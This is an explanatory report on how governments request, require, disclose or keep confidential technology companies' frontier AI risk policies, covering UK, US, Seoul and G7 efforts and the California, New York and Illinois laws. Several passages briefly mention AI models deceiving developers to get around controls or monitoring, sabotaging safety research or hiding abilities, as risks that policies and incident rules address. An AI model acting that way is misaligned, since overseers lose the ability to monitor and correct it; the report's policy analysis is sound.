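# Whether governments disclose technology companies' AI risk policies, and why some stay undisclosed

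## What AI risk policies are and who can release them

An AI risk policy is a technology company's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Companies publish these policies on their own websites, sometimes because a government asked and increasingly because a law requires it. Governments rarely publish them, and much of what companies file with governments stays confidential. The US government has also written its own framework for reviewing advanced models before release but has not published it.

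AI risk policies apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and go by different names. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, uses the term "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

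### What a policy contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies rely on capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company must add stronger protections to a model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk is typical. A model reaches it if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could manage with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's policy is to hold back such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

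Companies run tests, called evaluations, to learn whether a model has reached a threshold, and many policies specify when these happen. All twelve policies also describe safeguards against misuse of a released model. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight policies.

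A policy also specifies who makes the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), company experts assess the risks, and then the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Going ahead requires their explicit approval if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway.

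One company can have more than one policy. When SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirement and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so a reader has to look at both to know what the company has promised. The two documents also use the term "catastrophic risk" differently. SB 53 defines it with numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, while the voluntary policy uses it in a plain sense, for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems.

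### System cards and risk reports

A policy sets out how a company will assess its models. The results appear elsewhere, mainly in system cards and risk reports.

A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that it was releasing the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and that it rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

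A risk report is a company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose at a given time. It covers the company's models together and can include models that only its staff use. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything new. Each report has to describe how a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each possibility and the protections in place. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The misalignment chapter in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is more than sixty pages long, and its argument rests on eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

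Risk reports are recent. Anthropic published the first under its current policy in February 2026. The research organisation GovAI welcomed the format and hoped other companies would copy it, but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such reports still rely largely on self-reporting. System cards do too, because in both the company runs or commissions most of the tests and chooses how to describe them.

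### Who can release which document

Whether a government discloses a company's AI risk policy depends on which text is meant, because different people control the release of the company's public text, its internal or filed text, and the government's own rules and findings.

A company writes, publishes and revises its own policy, and Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023. A government can ask or require a company to publish. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release of 27 October 2023, records an early request. The Technology Secretary had asked leading companies for their policies the month before, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs. The government directed readers to the outlines on its summit website, but the companies had written them and agreed to their release. Even SB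 53, which makes publication a legal duty, sets only the topics a policy must cover and lets the company decide what it will do about each.

Companies often have a fuller version of the text they publish. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the complete final version of its risk reports. Ordinary staff get a version with a few passages removed, outside reviewers get a private version, and the public gets the most heavily edited one. Anthropic decides who sees each version, and it can also have control over what reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Anthropic had less control over METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),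 which followed about two weeks later. It could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

Companies also give governments some internal material as confidential filings, which officials must keep from the public. A company can normally still publish its own copy, although a contract to keep a partner's information private, export controls or national security rules may prevent it.

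Governments control their own rules for reviewing AI models and their own findings from testing them. A government can publish its guidance without any company's consent. On the day the six companies released their policies in 2023, the UK government released a paper on the safety practices it hoped to see from them. The US government, however, has withheld its seven-page review framework, dated 31 July 2026. It told the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in October that it would release none of the text, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

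### Trade secrets, classified information and freedom of information

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method or the design of a safeguard can qualify. Publication ends the protection, since competitors are then free to use the information. Even a private disclosure can put the protection at risk if the recipient has no duty to keep the information confidential. This is why Anthropic reserves the right to withhold a passage from its outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

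Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its release would harm national security. Only officials can apply or lift the marking, so a company cannot classify its own risk policy, however sensitive the contents. But a company that learns something classified from a government, for instance about how a hostile state might misuse a model, may not publish it, so its published documents will omit it.

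A freedom of information law lets anyone request government records, subject to listed exemptions. The US federal law is the Freedom of Information Act, and the states have their own versions, often called public records laws. An agency that refuses a request must cite an exemption, and the requester can ask a court to overturn the refusal. Bot Mutiny reports that the government cited three exemptions to withhold the review framework, including one for classified information, so officials treat at least part of those seven pages as a national security secret.

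These laws cover only government records, so a journalist cannot use them to demand a risk assessment from a private company. But once the company files that assessment with an agency, the agency's copy is a government record that anyone can request. Companies therefore have a reason to be wary of filing. To encourage candid filings, lawmakers can write an exemption into the law that requires them, as California's did in SB 53.

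### An illustration: one policy in four parts

Suppose a large developer subject to SB 53 keeps one complete internal document with four parts. The company is hypothetical, and the table simplifies what real developers do.

| Part | What the internal document contains | Where it usually ends up |
|---|---|---|
| General commitments | A promise to test every new model before release and to delay release if the safeguards are too weak | Public |
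| Test thresholds | The level of help with a biological weapon that triggers stronger safeguards, with the test questions and pass marks | Threshold public; sensitive test details redacted or left out |
| Security measures for model weights | Who can reach the weights, where the company stores them and how it detects intruders | Outline public; details redacted or left out |
| Internal-use assessment | The method for judging the risks when staff use a model inside the company, and the latest findings | Method public; summary of findings filed in confidence |

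The general commitments are easy to disclose. They reveal nothing that would help a competitor or an attacker, and the law requires the company to publish them on its website.

Companies usually publish the thresholds too, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. The tests behind them are more sensitive, because a detailed question about making a pathogen, with its marking scheme, could teach someone how to make one. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the public version of an April 2026 risk report on its model Mythos Preview because they would increase the risk of misuse or were commercially sensitive. A policy may also lack detail because the company has not settled it yet. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so there may be no fuller text on that point to release.

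Companies tend to describe their security for model weights only in general terms. Anthropic (2026) lists measures on its policy page such as requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders, and explains that it kept the description general so as not to help attackers. Readers are less likely to notice detail left out this way than a redaction. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a passage has to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A company that writes its public policy in general terms from the start has no redaction to explain. The contents page of Anthropic's first risk report shows both approaches. One entry reads only "[Appendix redacted]", and the entry directly below it is for a section on weight security that takes up about two pages.

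The company must describe its method for the internal-use assessment in its public policy. It sends a summary of the findings to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and that summary is exempt from the state's public records law. The secrecy binds only the state office, so the company could still publish the same findings itself. Anthropic publishes some of its own findings, and its August 2026 risk report includes its assessment of the harm that could come from its staff's use of its models.

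## Voluntary publication at governments' request

Before any law required AI companies to publish risk policies, governments got them to do so by asking publicly. A government names the companies, lists the topics they should cover and sets a deadline, usually the date of an international summit. It then posts the responses, or links to them, in one place. Companies can legally ignore the request, but the public can see which ones did not respond.

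Outsiders largely determine whether that embarrasses the company. After one such deadline, in February 2025, the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project released a tracker rating each company's policy. In the announcement, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, the group's director urged every company that had promised a policy to follow through.

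### The UK request of 2023

The British government used this method before the AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, made the request in September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it covered:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning a plan for managing risk as models become more capable
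- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- reporting on models and sharing information about them
- security, including the protection of model weights
- a channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers for AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- prevention and monitoring of misuse
- controls and audits of training data

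Seven companies published their AI risk policies at the UK government's request. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had done so by 27 October, and Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI assistant, followed within days. The government's page links to the policies on the companies' own websites. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology department said that publication would allow public scrutiny and encourage other developers to do the same.

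Readers could compare the companies' answers with the UK Government's paper on safety practices. On capability scaling, the paper suggested that a company state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and how dangerous a model would have to be before the company slowed or paused work. The government described these practices as a reference that companies did not have to adopt.

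Just before the summit, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, reviewed the government's requests and the companies' answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (posted as So8res, 2023). He called most of the nine requests reasonable but considered the lack of a request for independent risk assessments a glaring omission. He wanted a panel of actuaries to estimate how much danger each company posed, so that the public would not have to rely on the company's own assessment. He also wanted governments to plan for what to do when tests show that the leading companies cannot safely continue and smaller groups are close behind them.

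Soares thought none of the answers were adequate. He ranked Anthropic's first, OpenAI's second and Meta's last. He holds that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carries an unacceptable risk, so he would probably have rejected any answer from a company that planned to keep building stronger models.

Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same post, raised a problem with comparing them that does not depend on that view. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who report bugs and another offered $20,000. If a third gave no figure, a reader could not tell whether it paid more or less. Gray also noticed that DeepMind's answer mentioned bioweapons, while Microsoft's did not mention biological or nuclear risks or catastrophes. Soares had ranked Microsoft above DeepMind in a draft and reversed the order after hearing Gray's argument. Gray concluded that a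 fair comparison would also need the companies' track records and other statements.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The same seven companies had already made promises to the US government. The Biden administration announced these voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, and they applied only to models more powerful than any then available, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

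Only one of the eight White House commitments was mainly a promise to publish. Companies would report on their models' abilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, noted that this applied to every significant new public release. Such a report resembles a system card more than a risk policy. The British request covered many of the same topics but added responsible capability scaling, the part closest to what companies now publish as their risk policies.

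Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored the sixteen companies on them. A company got a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had fulfilled. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights.

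A company with a low score did not necessarily break its promises, because apart from the reporting commitment, the companies had never promised to make evidence public. Some also had good reason to keep security details private. But every security item was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could probably disclose more without harm. They also found that the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

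### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next request dealt directly with risk policies. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that had not already published a safety framework, the commitments' name for an AI risk policy, would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each framework had to set out how the company would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that point.

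According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the companies promised transparency, except about information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides for itself when the exception applies.

Four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a legal news service, named the four as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. All twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025 had signed the commitments.

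| When the company signed | Had published a policy | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| By February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The names in the right-hand column come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that includes the same twelve publishers and may not yet cover recent releases. Two of the eight companies without a policy had published related documents. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either as a framework for managing severe risks from frontier models.

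All three Chinese signatories are among the eight, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed domestic commitments in December 2024, in language close to that of the Seoul commitments, to test for severe threats and be open about what their models can and cannot do.

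### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 group of large advanced economies has tried to make companies' answers easier to compare by giving every company the same questionnaire. During Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, to find a way to monitor who follows the code. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025.

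Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI can take part if it is based in an eligible country. It answers questions on seven themes, including how it identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents, and must renew its report every year. The OECD publishes each report in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check before publication that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can ask for supporting information that stays private, but the report itself must not contain anything confidential, so organisations leave out whatever they want to keep secret.

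The first year produced 25 reports. The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026, and OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. By September, 31 had submitted reports. These included Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. Only a few of the reports come from companies that build frontier models, so the framework is mainly a survey of how organisations manage AI in general.

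Some large developers that pledged to report have yet to do so. Amazon and Mistral AI were both on the list in May, but the OECD's table of reports, with entries up to 19 November 2026, has none from Mistral AI and none from Amazon since 31 October 2025. Under the pilot rules, the OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants if more than a year passes without a new report.

The shared questions do make some comparisons possible. In the second version, several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one describes it. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations in the latest round build or use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight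 described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. The seven free-form answers that the UK received in 2023 could not have provided such counts.

### Where requests fall short

Companies that break these promises face no fine. Ten months after the Paris summit, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no qualifying policy, and they had faced nothing worse than criticism. Some promises of access to models have also gone unmet. Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported that three of them had still not done so by late April 2024.

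Requests also work best on companies already inclined to comply. The first seven signatories of the White House commitments averaged 69% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect the early signatories' ordinary practices were already closer to what the government wanted.

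Vague requests make it hard to judge whether a company has complied. The White House asked companies to "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without defining what would count. When two of the researchers scored the companies independently, they disagreed on about a quarter of the items, partly because the wording was loose. A common questionnaire helps, but organisations can still choose how much to write. In the 2025 reports listed in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the Japanese company ABEJA's answers fill 10 pages, Hitachi's 18 and Amazon's 23.

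A company can also publish a policy and later weaken it. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, objected to version 3.0 and urged Anthropic to reverse course. The Seoul commitments don't give governments a say over such revisions. They also let each company decide which risks are intolerable, so a company could relax its limits and still count as having published a policy.

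### What requests achieved

Even so, the number of published policies grew quickly. The first edition of METR's comparison, in August 2024, covered only three. The government requests cannot account for all of the policies. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, the month the UK government made its request, and OpenAI was already working on its own policy when the summit opened. Companies that published later may also have had future laws in mind. But the Seoul commitments gave them a specific document to produce by a set date, and more than half of the signatories did so.

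Some supporters expected legislation to follow. When the Seoul commitments were announced, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitments would lay a foundation for national laws. The White House commitments were also meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

Lawmakers have since turned much of what companies promised voluntarily into legal duties. METR presents passages from California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI alongside the company policies, and they clearly overlap. Like the Seoul commitments, both call for risk thresholds. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its own policy can now be breaking the law.

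## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California was the first US state to make AI companies publish their risk policies. Its law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 starts taking effect in stages on the same day. Each law requires companies to post some documents on their own websites and file others with a state agency. Those filings are exempt from public records requests.

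### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer becomes a large frontier developer, with many more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little would therefore be exempt from most of the law.

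SB 53 doesn't create a public list of the companies it covers, and outsiders can rarely measure how much computing power a company has used. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders could verify that the law applies to a company.

### What companies must publish

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, follow it and post it prominently on its website. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

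- using national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying protections when those tests point to a catastrophic risk
- reviewing the tests and protections before it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- securing the weights of unreleased models
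- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that its own staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of its internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

The word "approaches" is broad enough that a company could cover that item by writing that it seldom hires outside assessors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach" in its September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

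A frontier developer must also publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

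The duty to report depends on release, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A company can therefore use a powerful new model internally for months without publishing anything about it.

California's SB 53 requires a company to review its framework at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", so companies decide, at least at first, which edits count. Because the 30 days run from the change itself, the text as it stands would let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and tell the public a few weeks later. The Seoul commitments had no comparable requirement to explain changes publicly.

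### How redaction works

A company can remove passages from the documents it publishes under SB 53 only if the removal is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law. It cannot remove them just to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

The company must then describe and justify the removal in the published document, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

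No official approves a redaction in advance, and SB 53 does not require the company to send the full text to the state. The requirement to keep the original for five years matters mainly if the Attorney General investigates. A reader who suspects that a company has removed too much can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue under SB 53.

Suppose a hypothetical company is about to publish its report on a new model, and its managers want to take out three passages.

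The first passage names the software that monitors the servers storing the model's weights for intruders. An attacker could use those names to plan a break-in, so the cybersecurity ground applies. The company deletes them and prints a note: "Names of monitoring tools removed to protect our cybersecurity." It would have more trouble justifying removing the whole security section, because knowing only that the company monitors its servers wouldn't help an attacker much.

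Another passage reproduces twelve questions that testers used to check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, along with the model's score. Public safety is a good reason to remove the questions but a weaker reason to remove the score, because nobody could learn how to make a weapon from the score alone and the law requires a summary of the results.

In the last passage, the company admits it released the model before finishing a test that its framework requires. None of the permitted reasons for cutting text applies. Cutting the passage could be another violation, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company has complied with its framework. But the managers know nobody in government will see the original unless someone asks for it. The Attorney General would probably learn of the missed test only from an employee.

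### What companies file in confidence

SB 53 keeps three kinds of document confidential: summaries of the risks from internal use, reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from employees.

Large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries about their internal use of AI models every three months, but a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries cover the period when a company is using a model internally and the public has no report on it. Only office staff with a specific need to know may read them.

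Critical safety incidents are a narrower category than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, and this can include more than $1 billion of property damage even if nobody is hurt. The only kind of incident companies must report before any harm has occurred is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Companies have 15 days to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

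If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but no harm had followed, SB 53 would not require the company to tell the state. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Scott Singer and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

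Under SB 53, employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The company may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that forbids it. The law also protects disclosures to certain people inside the company, but it does not mention journalists.

California's public records law does not apply to any of these three kinds of document. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such a limit on public access. Their justification, a single sentence at the end of SB 53, is that the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if made public.

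The public will get a little of this information through yearly reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must combine the information, remove the companies' names and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must write a similar report about employees' disclosures. Because SB 53 covers so few companies, details of a single incident could easily identify the company involved, so the reports may contain little more than counts. The law does not require any public report on the internal-use summaries, even an anonymous one.

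### How internal-use assessments became confidential

Legislators originally planned to make the internal-use assessments public. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener issued on 9 July 2025, announced amendments that would turn SB 53 into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. A week later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that this version would require a developer to post on its website every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer would set the schedule, as a number of days, in its safety policy.

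By the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's next analysis, on 11 September, the bill no longer included that duty. Instead, companies would send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which would keep them confidential. The committee listed this among more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gave no separate reason for making the assessments confidential. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

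The legislators' public-safety argument does not fully explain why the final law keeps entire internal-use assessments from the public. The July version already let companies redact these assessments on the same grounds as any other document, with a note about each removal, so a company could have cut the dangerous passages and published the rest. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but the state receives only summaries, so it is hard to know how much candour California gained.

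Other public information disappeared between July and the final text:

| July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|
| Policy describes its contents "in specific detail" | Framework describes how the company "approaches" each matter |
| Results of risk assessments | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| How long outside testers had access, and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent to which outside evaluators took part |
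| The reasoning behind releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | No equivalent |

The July committee amendments also included yearly independent audits from 2030, which legislators later dropped. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. But they broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

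### What companies have published under SB 53

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if Anthropic breaks the framework, but breaking the voluntary policy would probably not be a violation in itself. Anthropic would still risk a penalty for making a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in that policy or elsewhere.

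SB 53 requires a company to describe and justify redactions in documents it publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic's visible redactions, such as the "[Appendix redacted]" entry in its first risk report, are in documents it committed to publish under its voluntary policy. If Anthropic does not rely on its risk reports to comply with SB 53, it can remove passages from them without explaining why.

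OpenAI's published policy led to the first public dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which means it could help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had rated companies' policies after the Seoul deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law.

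*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards the framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to guard against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs those safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had explained its meaning in the model's system card. Its tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute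 tests.

Critics rejected both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have rewritten it before the release.

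The wording matters because SB 53 excuses a false statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. If OpenAI's reading is wrong, it could still be penalised despite honestly believing that reading.

California's Attorney General could settle the matter but has not publicly done so. In February the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release appears to have become public since then.

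The Midas Project could make this complaint because it could compare OpenAI's published framework with the model's system card. OpenAI then had to defend its interpretation in public. But the published documents could not settle how autonomous the model was, because OpenAI had run the tests and judged the results itself.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had anticipated this weakness a few months earlier in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, tips from employees and the suspicions of the Attorney General. John Bailey takes a more favourable view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than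 detailed rules can follow. Both can be right, because detailed technical rules might well have gone out of date since 2025, while an audit would only have to compare a company's conduct with its own current policy.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amendment became law on 27 March 2026. It replaced most of the original text with provisions close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315.

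A company that meets California's thresholds for computing power and revenue also meets those in New York and Illinois. Under all three laws, it must address the same ten matters and follow the same 30-day rule, and it can redact information on the same grounds. The table shows how the laws differ, using California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

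| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Framework describes | How the company "approaches" each matter | "In detail" how it "handles" each matter | How the company "approaches" each matter |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another that the company chooses | Three months, or another that the state office agrees to | Three months, or another that the state agency agrees to |
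| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly state report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Public list of large developers | None | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

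New York's law could produce fuller documents because it requires companies to describe their practices in detail, while California's requires them only to describe their approach. One vague sentence about how a company secures its model weights would arguably meet California's requirement but hardly New York's. If companies post one framework for every state, as most probably will, Californians would also benefit from New York's stricter wording.

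New York also has more power to demand additional information from companies. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules that require companies to report or publish more, for instance about what happened after an incident. It can also make companies send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no such power.

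New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a statement with its name, offices and main owners before operating in the state. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. Each state publishes the names of the companies that have filed, so readers will know which companies should have a framework on their websites, something that remains unclear in California.

All three states have similar confidentiality rules. New York and Illinois also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. New York extends the exemption to any report that its office passes to another government body, so a requester can't get the report by asking that body instead.

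The penalties are small for companies of this size. A large developer has more than $500 million in revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of its revenue. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers.

### The Illinois audit

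Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complies with the law's requirements, including its own framework. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the audit the most significant difference between them.

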